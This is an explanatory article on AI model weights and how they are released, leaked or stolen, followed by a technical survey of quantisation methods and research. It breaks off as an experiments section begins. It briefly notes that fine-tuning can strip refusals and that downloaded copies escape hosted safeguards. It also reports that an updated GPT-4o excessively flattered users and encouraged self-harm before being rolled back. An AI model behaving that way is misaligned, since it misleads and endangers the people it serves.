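# Leaked and unrestricted AI model weights, and quantisation without retraining

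## Model weights, numerical precision and ways of release

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic with them. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish them for anyone to download, and sometimes weights reach the public without the developer's permission. Anyone with a copy can make it smaller by storing each number less precisely. This is called quantisation, and it works on a finished model without further training. It can let more people use the model, since a file of several hundred gigabytes is of little use to someone with a laptop.

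### What weights are

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. The developer starts with random numbers, runs text through the model, and repeatedly adjusts every number slightly so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) defines weights as the numerical parameters that determine how a model prioritises different parts of its input. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes them more plainly as billions of numbers that represent the model's knowledge.

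To answer a question, the program turns the text into numbers, multiplies them by one block of weights after another, and calculates a probability for every word or word fragment (a "token") that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. None of this requires the developer's involvement, and free programs such as llama.cpp can do it on an ordinary computer. Someone who took the weights of a model with a secret design would also need the code that runs them, but that code is usually tiny compared with the weights.

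The holder can also change the weights, usually by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on new examples at a small fraction of the original cost. A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes from training and is stored in the same weights as its knowledge of grammar and chemistry, so fine-tuning can change it too.

### Controls that exist only on a hosted service

A developer that runs a model on its own machines receives every request and sends every answer, so it can step in at either point. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the controls this allows: monitoring use, limiting the rate of requests, detecting odd activity, revoking access, updating safeguards, investigating abuse and shutting the model down. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) adds identity checks on customers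 and filters, which are separate programs that scan for and block harmful requests and answers. Anthropic used some of these controls after it found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It banned the accounts and reported them, according to CBS News.

Each of these controls stops working on a downloaded copy. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but the user can leave it switched off. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that when a host fixes a model, every customer gets the fix at once, whereas a corrected open-weight model helps only those who choose to install it.

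The clearest difference between hosted models and published weights is that a developer can fully withdraw only a hosted model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published. People were downloading it more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main public library of models. OpenAI could stop offering the weights, but it could not withdraw the copies people had already downloaded.

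Users also get past the safeguards of hosted models by wording requests cleverly (a "jailbreak"). The host may notice late or never, but it can respond once it does. Many people use open-weight models through a commercial host that is not the developer. That host can filter content and ban users, but a customer who dislikes its rules can use the same model elsewhere.

### Published, shared, leaked and stolen weights

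The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence review by a large group of experts, ranks levels of access to AI models from fully closed to fully open. At the most closed level, nobody outside the company can use the model. At the next levels, people can use it through an app, then through an interface for other programs (an API), then through an API that also allows fine-tuning. The developer keeps the weights in all of these cases. At more open levels, users can download the weights, and at the most open level they also get the training data and code, with no restrictions on use. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places its critical boundary at the point where the weights become public, because people can then copy, modify and redistribute the model without the developer being able to see it.

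An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights for download. The press often calls such models "open source", but most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code, and some attach licences that limit use. The missing data and code make little difference to who can run the model.

Some developers give the weights only to selected users, such as approved researchers or outside auditors, perhaps as the first stage of a wider release. An agreement binds these recipients, but their copies work like any other, so the weights are only about as secure as the least careful recipient keeps them.

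Leaked weights are weights made public without the developer's permission. Weight theft means taking weights from a developer's systems. Either can happen without the other, since an intelligence service might steal a model and keep it secret, or a researcher given legitimate access might post the weights online. The *International AI Safety Report* treats both together, and warns that a stolen closed model could carry the risks of an open-weight one, potentially without any of the mitigations. One likely reason is that a developer who plans to publish can prepare for it, for instance by excluding dangerous material from the training data, while the developer of a closed model may have relied on filters that run on its servers and are not part of the weights.

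"Unrestricted weights" are published or leaked weights that anyone can obtain and run outside the developer's control. The developer cannot recall either kind. Hugging Face and similar sites can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report* describes as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but motivated users can find copies elsewhere. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never reverse that decision.

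Distillation, which news reports sometimes describe as theft, differs from all of these because no one obtains the original weights. Someone sends a model a large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains a new model to imitate them. The new model has its own weights and may match the original well on some tasks and poorly on others. Because the questions have to pass through the developer's service, rate limits and account bans still have some effect.

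### Bits per weight and the size of the file

A computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, and the size of the file follows directly:

size in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Quantisation usually starts from weights in BF16, a 16-bit format that uses half its bits for the exponent and so covers both very large and very small values. INT8 uses 8 bits and can represent 256 values, while INT4 uses 4 bits and can represent only 16. A "4-bit" file takes more than 4 bits per weight because it also stores a scaling factor for each small group of weights. With one 16-bit factor for every 32 weights, the average is 4.5 bits per weight.

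| Weights in the model | At 16 bits | At 4.5 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 3.9 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 39 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2 TB | 0.56 TB |

Real file sizes match the formula. The documentation for llama.cpp's *quantize* conversion tool gives 4.9 GB for the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and 249 GB for the 405-billion-weight version, both at the Q4_K_M quantisation level. It compares these with originals of 32 GB and 1,625 GB, but those are 32-bit files, twice the size of the usual 16-bit ones, so the saving looks larger than it is for most users. Llama.cpp stores models in its own file format, GGUF, with quantisation levels from Q8_0 down to Q2_K and, in some newer variants, lower. The digit in a level's name is only a rough guide to the bits per weight, which for Llama 3.1 are 4.9 at Q4_K_M and 3.2 at Q2_K.

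The program normally loads the whole file into working memory, so a model that takes 39 GB on disk needs at least 39 GB of memory. The running conversation and intermediate results take up more, and Inventive HQ, a company blog, suggests allowing another 1 to 2 GB on top of those. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of the weights to produce each token. This reduces the computation, but the other weights generally still have to be in memory.

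Quantisation also tends to speed up answers. In llama.cpp's measurements, the 8-billion-weight model produced 29 tokens a second at 16 bits and 72 at Q4_K_M, because the machine fetches fewer bytes for each token. Reading in a long prompt slowed from 923 tokens a second to 822. The program stores weights in few bits but converts them back to higher precision before it calculates, according to Qwen's *llama.cpp* documentation, and this extra step is a plausible cause of the slowdown.

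### What hardware each size needs

A 7-billion-weight model needs a graphics card with 16 GB or more of memory at 16 bits per weight, but fits on a good phone at 4.5 bits. According to 24tv.ua's *Новые смартфоны и ноутбуки Apple могут запускать рекордно большие модели ИИ*, a second-hand account of figures from Apple, an iPhone or iPad with 16 GB of memory can run models with 14 billion active weights.

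According to the same account, 70-billion-weight models run on a MacBook Air or Mac mini with 64 GB of memory. Such a model would take 70 GB at 8 bits, so the claim must assume a lower precision. Inventive HQ estimates that the 4-bit file fits across two 24 GB graphics cards in a desktop PC. The 16-bit original, at 140 GB, is too large for either setup.

A trillion weights at 4.5 bits each need slightly more than the 512 GB of memory in the largest Mac Studio, Apple's desktop workstation. Owners can link several machines so that they share memory. *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* (Weinbach, 2025) described such a system, and Engadget's *You can turn a cluster of Macs into an AI supercomputer* reported that four linked machines can run Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In October 2026 Meta released Muse Spark Open with this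 arrangement in mind. The model has 816 billion weights, of which 42 billion are active at a time, according to Digital Trends' *Meta wants you to run its powerful new AI model*. Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (2026) reported that it needs 1 TB of memory, which can come from two 512 GB machines or from four 256 GB machines costing roughly $38,000. At 16 bits the weights alone would fill 1.6 TB.

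Apple (2026) advertises that linked Mac Studios can load the largest open-weight models available. However, hardware that can load a model can't necessarily serve it well. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights in about 1.56 TB of files. *Kimi K3's open weights are here*, from iGeeksBlog, reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips used in AI data centres. *Kimi K3*, from the rental company Vast.ai, claims that one server with eight of NVIDIA's B300 chips is enough. The two figures may not be comparable, since Vast.ai has chips to rent out and Moonshot may be thinking of a service with many simultaneous users.

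### Quantisation after training and during training

Post-training quantisation rounds the weights of a finished model without retraining it. Some methods first run sample text, called calibration data, through the model to find out which weights matter most. People other than the original developer can quantise a model. For example, *Kimi-K2-Instruct-quantized.w4a16* (2025) is a copy of Moonshot's trillion-weight Kimi K2 that the software company Red Hat converted from 16 bits to INT4. The conversion cut disk size and memory needs by about 75%.

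Quantisation-aware training applies rounding during training, so the model adjusts to low precision while it is still learning. It needs training data and far more computing power than post-training quantisation, and mostly developers use it. Apple uses it for the models that run on its devices, according to LeMagIT's *Optimisation matérielle et frugalité*. Moonshot used it for Kimi K3, whose published files are therefore already in a 4-bit format, about a quarter of the size they would be at 16 bits. Shrinking them further means going below 4 bits. For someone who has only a 16-bit file, post-training quantisation is the practical route.

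### How researchers measure the effects

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a piece of text, so lower is better. It is the exponential of the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 5 means the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. An older table from llama.cpp lists 5.25 for a 13-billion-weight model at 16 bits and 5.39 at 4.5 bits, a rise of 2.5% for a file about a quarter of the size. Measuring perplexity takes little computation, but it averages over ordinary text and can miss a change in one narrow ability or in how the model handles dangerous requests.

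The refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. The attack success rate is the share that it fulfils. The two may not add up to 100%, because a model may also give an unusable answer, such as the nonsense a badly quantised model may produce. Both rates depend on the choice of requests and on who or what judges the answers. They also depend on the number of attempts. One chart in the *International AI Safety Report* shows success rates when attackers have ten attempts at each model, which are higher than they would be with one attempt.

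### Why smaller files matter for unrestricted weights

According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, another party can quantise downloaded weights for cheaper deployment and redistribute the result without the developer's cooperation or knowledge. A smaller file is easier to copy. At 100 megabits a second, the 16-bit version of a 70-billion-weight model takes a little over three hours to download, and the 4.5-bit version takes about 50 minutes. The smaller version is also cheaper to host and runs on machines that people already own. Only one person has to do the conversion, since everyone else can download the result.

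Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open-weight models still take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so the risk of misuse at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors. That seems right for Kimi K3 and its 64 accelerators. The argument is less reassuring for a model that runs on $38,000 worth of desktop computers, which a company or criminal group could easily afford, though it is a lot of money for a hobbyist.

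## Theory: how rounding works and what error it causes

The simplest way to quantise a model is round-to-nearest, which replaces each weight with the closest value that the format allows. Its main weakness is that one unusually large weight increases the rounding error of the other weights that share its scale. Most of the more elaborate methods are designed to avoid this problem.

### Rounding one group of weights

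The symmetric version of 4-bit round-to-nearest uses 15 of the 16 available values, the whole numbers from −7 to 7, so that zero sits in the middle. For a group of weights that share one scale *s*:

s = largest absolute value in the group ÷ 7

q = round(w ÷ s)

restored weight = s × q

The file stores an integer *q* for each weight *w* and one step size *s* for the group, and the program multiplies the two when it needs the weight. Since *q* is the whole number nearest to w ÷ s, it differs from that quotient by at most one half, so the restored weight is off by at most s/2. If the errors are spread evenly between −s/2 and s/2, their average is zero and their variance (the average squared error) is s²/12. That assumption holds fairly well when the steps are small compared with the weights, and poorly when most weights round to zero.

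Suppose the weights in the group are 0.12, −0.53, 0.31 and 0.70. The largest value is 0.70, so *s* = 0.1. Dividing by *s* gives 1.2, −5.3, 3.1 and 7, which round to 1, −5, 3 and 7. Adding a fifth weight, an outlier of 7.0, raises *s* to 1.0.

| Original weight | 0.12 | −0.53 | 0.31 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restored, without the outlier (s = 0.1) | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Restored, with the outlier (s = 1.0) | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

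Without the outlier, the largest error is 0.03, within the limit of 0.05. With it, two of the four weights round to zero and the other two are off by 0.47 and 0.30, although the outlier is reproduced exactly. The total squared error on the four weights rises from 0.0014 to 0.42, about 300 times as much. The variance formula gives only a 100-fold increase, because *s* grew tenfold, but the formula describes an average, and four weights are too few to follow it closely.

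With *b* bits, the 7 in the formula becomes 2^(b−1) − 1, which is 127 at 8 bits, 3 at 3 bits and 1 at 2 bits. The steps at 4 bits are 18 times as wide as at 8 bits. Going from 4 bits to 3 multiplies the error variance by 5.4, and going from 3 to 2 multiplies it by 9. This fits what researchers see in practice. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) treats 8-bit rounding as nearly lossless and does not study it. In *GSQ*, Dadgarnia, Tabesh and colleagues (2026) describe an "error wall" at 3 to 4 bits for methods that round one weight at a time.

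### Small groups and what their scales cost

An outlier harms only the weights that share its scale. In a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights with one scale, a single outlier widens the steps for nearly 17 million others, compared with 127 if each group of 128 weights has its own scale. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, give 128 as the typical group size. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* left whole-matrix scales out of its 4-bit experiments because they did much worse than finer groups.

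Storing a 16-bit scale for each group adds 16 ÷ 128 = 0.125 bits per weight in groups of 128 and 0.5 bits in groups of 32, which accounts for the 4.5-bit files in the previous section. The "2-bit" and "3-bit" models of Dadgarnia and colleagues take 2.13 and 3.13 bits per weight. Several of the methods they compare against take 2.25 and 3.25, because these also store a "zero point", an offset for groups whose weights do not centre on zero. In groups of 16, a 16-bit scale would add a whole bit per weight, and it may be better to use that bit for the weights themselves.

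### From weight error to output error

A layer of the model multiplies its weights by a list of inputs, called activations, and adds up the products. Rounding changes the sum by e₁x₁ + e₂x₂ + …, where each *e* is the rounding error of one weight and each *x* is the input it meets. In the example without the outlier, the errors are −0.02, 0.03, −0.01 and 0. If all four inputs are 1, these cancel and the output is exactly right. If the second input is 10, the output is off by 0.27. Assuming independent, evenly spread errors, the variance of the output error is

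(s² ÷ 12) × (x₁² + x₂² + …)

So an error on a weight that meets large inputs does far more damage than the same error elsewhere. Early quantisation methods tried to keep the restored weights Ŵ close to the originals W. As Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues explain, more recent ones minimise the change in the layer's output instead:

minimise ‖XWᵀ − XŴᵀ‖

Here X holds the inputs to a layer. These can't be computed from the weights alone, so these methods run calibration data through the model and record each layer's inputs.

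### Keeping outliers apart or rescaling them

LLM.int8(), which Dettmers and colleagues published in 2022, rounds both weights and activations to 8 bits so that the machine can multiply integers. This is difficult in large models because a few input dimensions carry values far larger than the rest. LLM.int8() detects these dimensions while the model is running, multiplies them in 16 bits and everything else in INT8, then adds the two results. According to Dadgarnia and colleagues, 99.9% of the dimensions are multiplied in INT8. Because the method detects outliers as the model runs, it needs no calibration data, and it involves no optimisation. It uses about half the memory of a 16-bit model, which is a modest saving by current standards.

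AWQ quantises only the weights, usually to 4 bits. Multiplying a weight by some factor *a* and dividing its input by *a* leaves the product unchanged. AWQ rounds the weight after the multiplication, so the division also shrinks the rounding error. It does this for the channels with large activations. In the example where the second input is 10, a factor of 1.3 turns −0.53 into −0.689, which rounds to −0.7. After the division, the weight acts as −0.538, and the size of the output error falls from 0.27 to about 0.11. A factor above 1.32 would make this weight the largest in the group, which would widen the steps and make rounding coarser for the other three. To balance these effects, AWQ sets each channel's factor to the average size of its activations raised to a power between 0 and 1. It tries a range of powers and keeps the one with the smallest output error on the calibration data.

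SmoothQuant uses the same identity for a different purpose. It rounds the activations as well as the weights, so it shrinks the large activations and enlarges the matching weights until both can be rounded to 8 bits with little error.

### GPTQ: correcting the weights that remain

Frantar and colleagues introduced GPTQ in 2022. It minimises the output error above, one layer at a time, and it does so by letting the weights that are still unrounded make up for the errors of those already rounded. The steps are:

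1. Run calibration data through the model and calculate the matrix H = 2XᵀX, which records how large each input is and how far the inputs rise and fall together.
2. Round one weight in each row.
3. Shift the unrounded weights in the same row to cancel as much of the resulting output error as possible.
4. Go on to the next weight, until none remain.

The shift in step 3 has an exact formula. If *w* is the weight just rounded, ŵ is its new value and *k* is its position in the row, the change to each remaining weight *j* is

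−(w − ŵ) × [H⁻¹]ⱼₖ ÷ [H⁻¹]ₖₖ

H contains second derivatives of the output error, which is why GPTQ is described as using "second-order information". The formula comes from Optimal Brain Surgeon, a 1993 method for deleting weights from a network.

Suppose, for example, that two weights are both 0.14, the step is 0.1, and their two inputs are always equal. Round-to-nearest makes both weights 0.1, so together they contribute 0.2 times the input instead of 0.28. GPTQ rounds the first to 0.1, adds the missing 0.04 to the second, and rounds the resulting 0.18 to 0.2, so together they contribute 0.3 times the input. The second weight ends up further from its original value than with round-to-nearest, but the output error falls from 0.08 to 0.02 times the input.

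GPTQ uses optimisation, since each shift solves a least-squares problem, but it does not train the model by gradient descent and needs only one pass through the layers. Dadgarnia and colleagues ran it with 512 samples of calibration text, which they call standard.

### Rotations

Another way to deal with an outlier is to spread it over its neighbours. A rotation matrix R satisfies RRᵀ = I, so rotating both the inputs and the weights leaves the layer's output as it was:

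(XR)(WR)ᵀ = XRRᵀWᵀ = XWᵀ

A standard rotation (a Hadamard matrix, whose entries here are all plus or minus one half) turns the four weights 0.12, −0.53, 0.31 and 7.0 into 3.45, −3.02, −3.86 and 3.67. The largest magnitude falls from 7.0 to 3.86, so the 4-bit step drops from 1.0 to 0.55. The total squared error falls from 0.33 to 0.13, and rotating back does not change it because rotation preserves lengths. The benefit grows with the number of weights, and a lone outlier spread evenly over 4,096 weights shrinks by a factor of 64.

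QuaRot uses fixed rotations of this type, which need no calibration data. SpinQuant learns its rotations by gradient descent on calibration text, because some rotations work better than others. QuIP# combines a random rotation with a list of allowed patterns for eight weights at a time, and uses calibration data to choose among them. Rotation also combines well with GPTQ. *Budget-Aware Compression Pipeline for Single-GPU LLM Inference* (2026) reports a perplexity of 11.86 for Llama 2 7B with QuaRot alone and 8.32 with QuaRot and GPTQ together. SmoothQuant, which was designed for 8 bits, reached 220 in the same comparison with 4-bit weights and activations.

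### K-quants and the importance matrix

The GGUF files that people run with llama.cpp mostly use "k-quants", which save space by rounding the scales too. In the Q4_K format, 256 weights form a block of eight groups, each with a 6-bit scale and a 6-bit offset. The block also has two 16-bit numbers that convert the scales and offsets back to full size. Q4_K therefore uses 4.5 bits per weight, the same as plain groups of 32 with 16-bit scales, even though it also stores an offset for each group. The Q4_K_M level stores some of the more sensitive matrices at higher precision, which raises the average for Llama 3.1 to the 4.9 bits given in llama.cpp's documentation.

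Lin and Sun (2026), in *PRISM*, class k-quants as round-to-nearest without calibration data. That is right for the basic version, although the converter does try several scales for each group and keep the best one. The user can also supply an importance matrix. To make one, llama.cpp runs sample text through the model and records the average of x² for each input. The converter then chooses scales and integers that minimise

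h₁(w₁ − ŵ₁)² + h₂(w₂ − ŵ₂)² + …

where each *h* is one of those averages. These are, up to a constant, the diagonal entries of GPTQ's matrix H. The importance matrix therefore covers how large the inputs are, but leaves out how they vary together, so one weight cannot make up for another.

| Method | How it limits the damage | Calibration data | Optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest | One scale per small group | No | None |
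| LLM.int8() | Keeps outlier dimensions in 16 bits | No | None |
| AWQ | Rescales channels with large activations | Yes | Search over a few scaling powers |
| GPTQ | Corrects the weights not yet rounded | Yes | Least squares, layer by layer |
| QuaRot | Spreads outliers with a fixed rotation | No | None |
| SpinQuant | Spreads outliers with a learned rotation | Yes | Gradient descent on the rotation |
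| QuIP# | Random rotation, eight weights at a time | Yes | Search for the best pattern |
| K-quants | Small groups with rounded scales | Only with an importance matrix | Search over scales |

### Training data and the cost of rounding

Two models of the same size can lose different amounts from the same rounding, depending on how their developers trained them. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, looked for a formula. They trained 465 language models, most of them very small, with 30 to 220 million weights and 1.5 to 26 billion tokens of text. They then quantised each model to several precisions and measured the rise in its loss, the average of −log *p* from which perplexity follows. For models trained in 16 bits, this formula fitted well:

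added loss = C × (D^γ_D ÷ N^γ_N) × e^(−P ÷ γ_P)

D is the number of training tokens, N the number of weights and P the number of bits per weight after rounding. C and the three γ's are positive constants fitted to the results. The added loss grows exponentially as bits are removed. The exponents on D and N are similar, so the added loss depends roughly on D/N, the number of training tokens per weight. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more text stores more information in each weight, so disturbing a weight destroys more information.

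This has an odd consequence. The loss before rounding falls with more data, in proportion to D^(−β), while the loss from rounding rises. Adding the two and setting the derivative to zero gives the amount of data at which the quantised model is best:

D* = [β B N^γ_N e^(P ÷ γ_P) ÷ (γ_D C)]^(1 ÷ (γ_D + β))

Here B is the constant in front of D^(−β). Training past D* improves the 16-bit model but worsens the quantised one. D* rises with model size and steeply with the number of bits, so at 8 bits it is far too large to reach. It could matter for small models at 3 bits.

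Developers train small models on a great deal of text. A widely used rule from 2022 says that about 20 tokens per weight makes the best use of training compute. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) lists Llama 2 7B with 2 trillion tokens and Gemma 7B with 6 trillion, or about 290 and 860 per weight. Kumar and colleagues put Llama 3 8B at about 2,000. Developers do this because a small model trained for longer costs less to run than a large one of the same quality. For the same reason, people most want small models on laptops and phones.

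*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reached a similar result using saved intermediate versions of the Pythia models. It found that the added loss grew with the amount of training data, D, as D to the power 0.53, so ten times the data produced 3.4 times the added loss.

### A different explanation: the learning rate

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues dispute the cause. They quantised hundreds of intermediate versions of models from six open families, with up to 32 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, far beyond Kumar's range. The training schedule of one model, SmolLM3, helps to separate the effect of training length from that of the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). Its developers kept the learning rate constant for about 10 trillion tokens and then reduced it towards zero. The error from 4-bit rounding rose early in the constant phase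 and then barely changed until the learning rate fell, when it rose sharply.

Then they trained their own models with 160 million weights on between 10 and 100 billion tokens, holding the learning rate constant and then lowering it at the end of each run. Rounding error was similar whatever the amount of data. They reproduced Kumar's result when they repeated the experiment with its original schedule, in which the learning rate falls gradually throughout training. With the constant-then-falling schedule, the error grew more slowly with data for a 70-million-weight model and did not grow for the 160-million-weight model.

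Their proposed reason connects to the variance formula. Near the end of training, the loss sits close to the bottom of a valley, and moving the weights in a random direction raises it by an amount that depends on how steep the sides are. If each rounding error is independent with variance s²/12, the expected rise is approximately

(s² ÷ 24) × (sum of the curvatures)

where the sum of the curvatures is the trace of the loss's matrix of second derivatives. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues estimated this trace during training. It stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose sharply as the learning rate fell, much like the quantisation error. They present this as a hypothesis about the cause, not a proof. Higher learning rates also gave models that lost less from rounding, and so did averaging the weights of several versions. The released SmolLM3 is itself an average of two versions,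 and quantisation harmed it less than either of them.

The case against data as a cause isn't conclusive. Their own 70-million-weight model still lost more with more training, and they saw a slight increase even at a constant learning rate. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* also found that 4-bit error rises with the number of tokens and falls with model size, in models that had rounding throughout training. More recently, *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026) split the extra loss from low-precision training into two parts, one for rounding's effect on the model's capacity and one for its effect on the training updates. That seems sensible given these results, since the first formula didn't account for the course of training. For someone choosing a model to quantise, a high number of tokens per weight is a useful warning sign but a poor predictor on its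 own. Only the developer can adjust the learning rate, so this remedy isn't available to the person downloading the file.

### Models released in 4-bit form

Some developers now round their own models' weights during training. OpenAI did this in the later stages of training its gpt-oss models, which it published in 2025 with most of their weights in MXFP4. In this 4-bit floating-point format, every 32 weights share an 8-bit scale, so each weight takes 4.25 bits on average. Moonshot did much the same for Kimi K2 Thinking, using INT4 for the expert weights that make up most of the model.

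Kumar's formula accounts for the benefit of low-precision training with an extra factor, 1 − e^(−c(P_train − P_post)), where *c* is another fitted constant, P_train is the precision during training and P_post is the precision afterwards. When the two precisions are equal, the factor is zero and there is no further loss. But low-precision training also leaves a model with fewer "effective" weights, N × (1 − e^(−P ÷ γ)), so it behaves like a smaller model, and smaller models lose more from rounding. In Kumar's experiments the benefit was larger, and the models trained at low precision lost less overall.

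The same formulas give 7 to 8 bits as the most efficient precision for training from start to finish, and suggest that going below 4 bits would require a model more than four times as large. We can infer little from this about gpt-oss or Kimi K2 Thinking, because their developers introduced rounding only after the main training run. Research also continues on even lower precision. BitNet b1.58, for example, is trained from the start with weights of only −1, 0 and 1, which is equivalent to 1.58 bits each (the base-2 logarithm of 3). *Post-Training Ternarization of Qwen3-4B Capability, Effective Bit Budget, Storage Compression, and Deployment* (2026) stresses that this is very different from converting a finished model to the same three values.

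Shrinking a natively 4-bit model means going to 3 or 2 bits, where simple rounding works badly. There may also be no 16-bit original to compare the result with.

### The best methods of 2026

Until recently, using 2-bit weights meant giving up the simple grid. Methods such as QTIP and AQLM round several weights together, choosing from a stored list or a coded sequence of patterns. They are more accurate at 2 bits, but decoding the weights takes more computation, so the model runs only slightly faster than the 16-bit version. GSQ examines whether the problem was the ordinary grid itself or a poor choice of grid points.

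GSQ starts from a GPTQ solution and reconsiders each choice. For every weight, it keeps a score for each candidate value. At 2 bits there are four candidates. At higher precision it considers only the current grid point and two steps either way, because larger moves are rare. It then turns the scores ℓ into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp((κℓᵢ + gᵢ) ÷ τ) ÷ (the sum of the same expression over all candidates)

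The *g* terms are random noise, which sometimes lets lower-scoring candidates take a larger share, κ sets how much the scores count relative to the noise, and τ is a "temperature". During optimisation, the weight is a blend of the candidates in these proportions. Because the blend can change smoothly, unlike a rounded number, gradient descent can adjust both the scores and the scales to reduce the output error. The temperature falls from 2 to 0.05 during this process, which pushes each blend towards a single candidate. At the end, GSQ keeps only the candidate with the highest score. It quantises the model one block at a time, and in ordinary models it feeds each new block the output of the blocks already quantised, so that later choices can compensate for earlier errors.

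The unquantised 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 averaged 73.7% over five question sets. Quantised to 2 bits, it averaged 37.5% with GPTQ, 68.6% with GSQ and 69.9% with QTIP. Most of GPTQ's failure at 2 bits therefore came from poor choices on the grid, so better choices can improve small files in ordinary formats. Dadgarnia and colleagues also applied GSQ to a public Q2_K file of Qwen3-8B and raised its average on three harder tests from 50.0 to 56.3 without changing the format, compared with 65.2 for the unquantised model.

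They also reduced most of the weights in Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-weight model that Moonshot stores at about 4.5 bits per weight, to 2.13 bits. At that rate a trillion weights take about 270 GB, which would fit easily in the memory of the largest Mac Studio. Scores in mathematics and coding held up, but scores on a set of difficult science questions fell. The calibration text was mostly mathematics and code, and in a separate test on a Qwen model, a broader mixture recovered about half of a similar loss. The choice of calibration text therefore has some influence over which abilities survive.

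GSQ took 10 hours on a server with eight H200 chips for the 8-billion-weight Llama and 68 hours for the 70-billion-weight one. It is near the border between quantisation and retraining because it uses gradient descent on about 17 million tokens of text, but each weight can only move to a nearby grid point. It also takes much more work than round-to-nearest, which needs no data, though only one person has to do it for each model. Other papers address parts of the same problem. *ReQuant* (2026) refines the choices on a fixed grid, and *Optimal Post-Training Quantization Scales and Where to Find Them* (2026) concentrates on the scales.

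### From numerical error to behaviour

All these methods minimise a numerical error in the weights or in one layer's output, but the effect of that error after dozens of layers is less obvious. In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-32B with an untrained copy whose weights were random. Rounding to 4 bits disturbed the two sets of weights almost equally, yet the error in the final internal state was 5.5 times as large in the untrained model, a difference that the weight error alone can't explain.

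Each block in these models adds an update to a running list of numbers. If Δh is the error that reaches a block and Δu is the error in the block's update, the squared error afterwards is

‖Δh‖² + ‖Δu‖² + 2⟨Δh, Δu⟩

In the trained model, the last term was usually negative, meaning that new errors tended to point against old ones and partly cancel them. Over the first 48 of the model's 64 blocks, this removed half of the squared error that the updates added. When Chen and colleagues removed the cancellation in the middle blocks, the final error relative to the size of the internal state nearly tripled. The last step, which converts the internal state into a score for each possible token, reduced the error's effect further. Rounding had rotated the internal state by about 12.5 degrees on average, but its angle to any given token's direction changed by only 0.16 degrees, because in thousands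 of dimensions a rotation usually moves the state almost perpendicular to any given direction.

Lin and Sun go further and prove a limit on how much the loss can change:

change in loss ≤ K₁ × √[(ρ₀ − ρ₁)² + 2ρ₀ρ₁(1 − Ω)] + K₂ × (change in the output layer)

ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the typical lengths of the final internal vectors before and after quantisation, and Ω measures how closely the two sets line up, with 1 for a perfect match. The K's are constants that reflect how strongly the loss can react. The second part is zero if the quantiser leaves the output layer alone. Every variant they tested respected the limit, and it ranked quantised versions by damage quite well, with an average rank correlation of 0.875. As an estimate of the actual damage it is very loose, since it assumes the worst possible sensitivity at every token.

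A tighter bound on the loss would still not determine how the model behaves, because the loss is an average over tokens. If one token in 10,000 becomes much less likely, with its −log *p* rising by 5, the average rises by only 0.0005. That token could be the one where the model starts to refuse a request or to answer it. Even between two good methods, the one with lower perplexity can give fewer correct answers. In *Budget-Aware Compression Pipeline for Single-GPU LLM Inference*, GPTQ gave a 70-billion-weight model lower perplexity than AWQ did at the same file size, but AWQ's version answered more questions correctly on four tests.

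Quantising Qwen3-32B lowered its average accuracy on six benchmarks by only 0.43 percentage points. Yet the quantised model's most probable next token differed from the original's at 8 to 13% of positions, or roughly 25 to 38 places in a 300-token passage. Many of those differences may be harmless swaps between near-synonyms. But Chen and colleagues compared the two models on identical text, one token at a time. In use, a model continues from its own output, so a single different token can change the rest of the answer, and their theory does not cover this effect.

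## Experiments on capability: what models lose when quantised

Researchers usually measure what a model loses when quantised by giving the original and its quantised copies the same tests and comparing the scores. At 8 bits, the copies nearly always do about as well as the original. Results at 4 bits vary a lot. Many models lose only a point or two, but one small model lost most of its ability to write working code. Below 4 bits, large losses are common in small models.

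### One model at several precisions

Researchers take one model, usually at 16 bits, make copies rounded to lower precision, and ask every version the same questions in the same words. Most set the "temperature" to 0, which makes the model pick its most probable token every time, so that chance doesn't affect the answers. Any difference in score should then come from the rounding.

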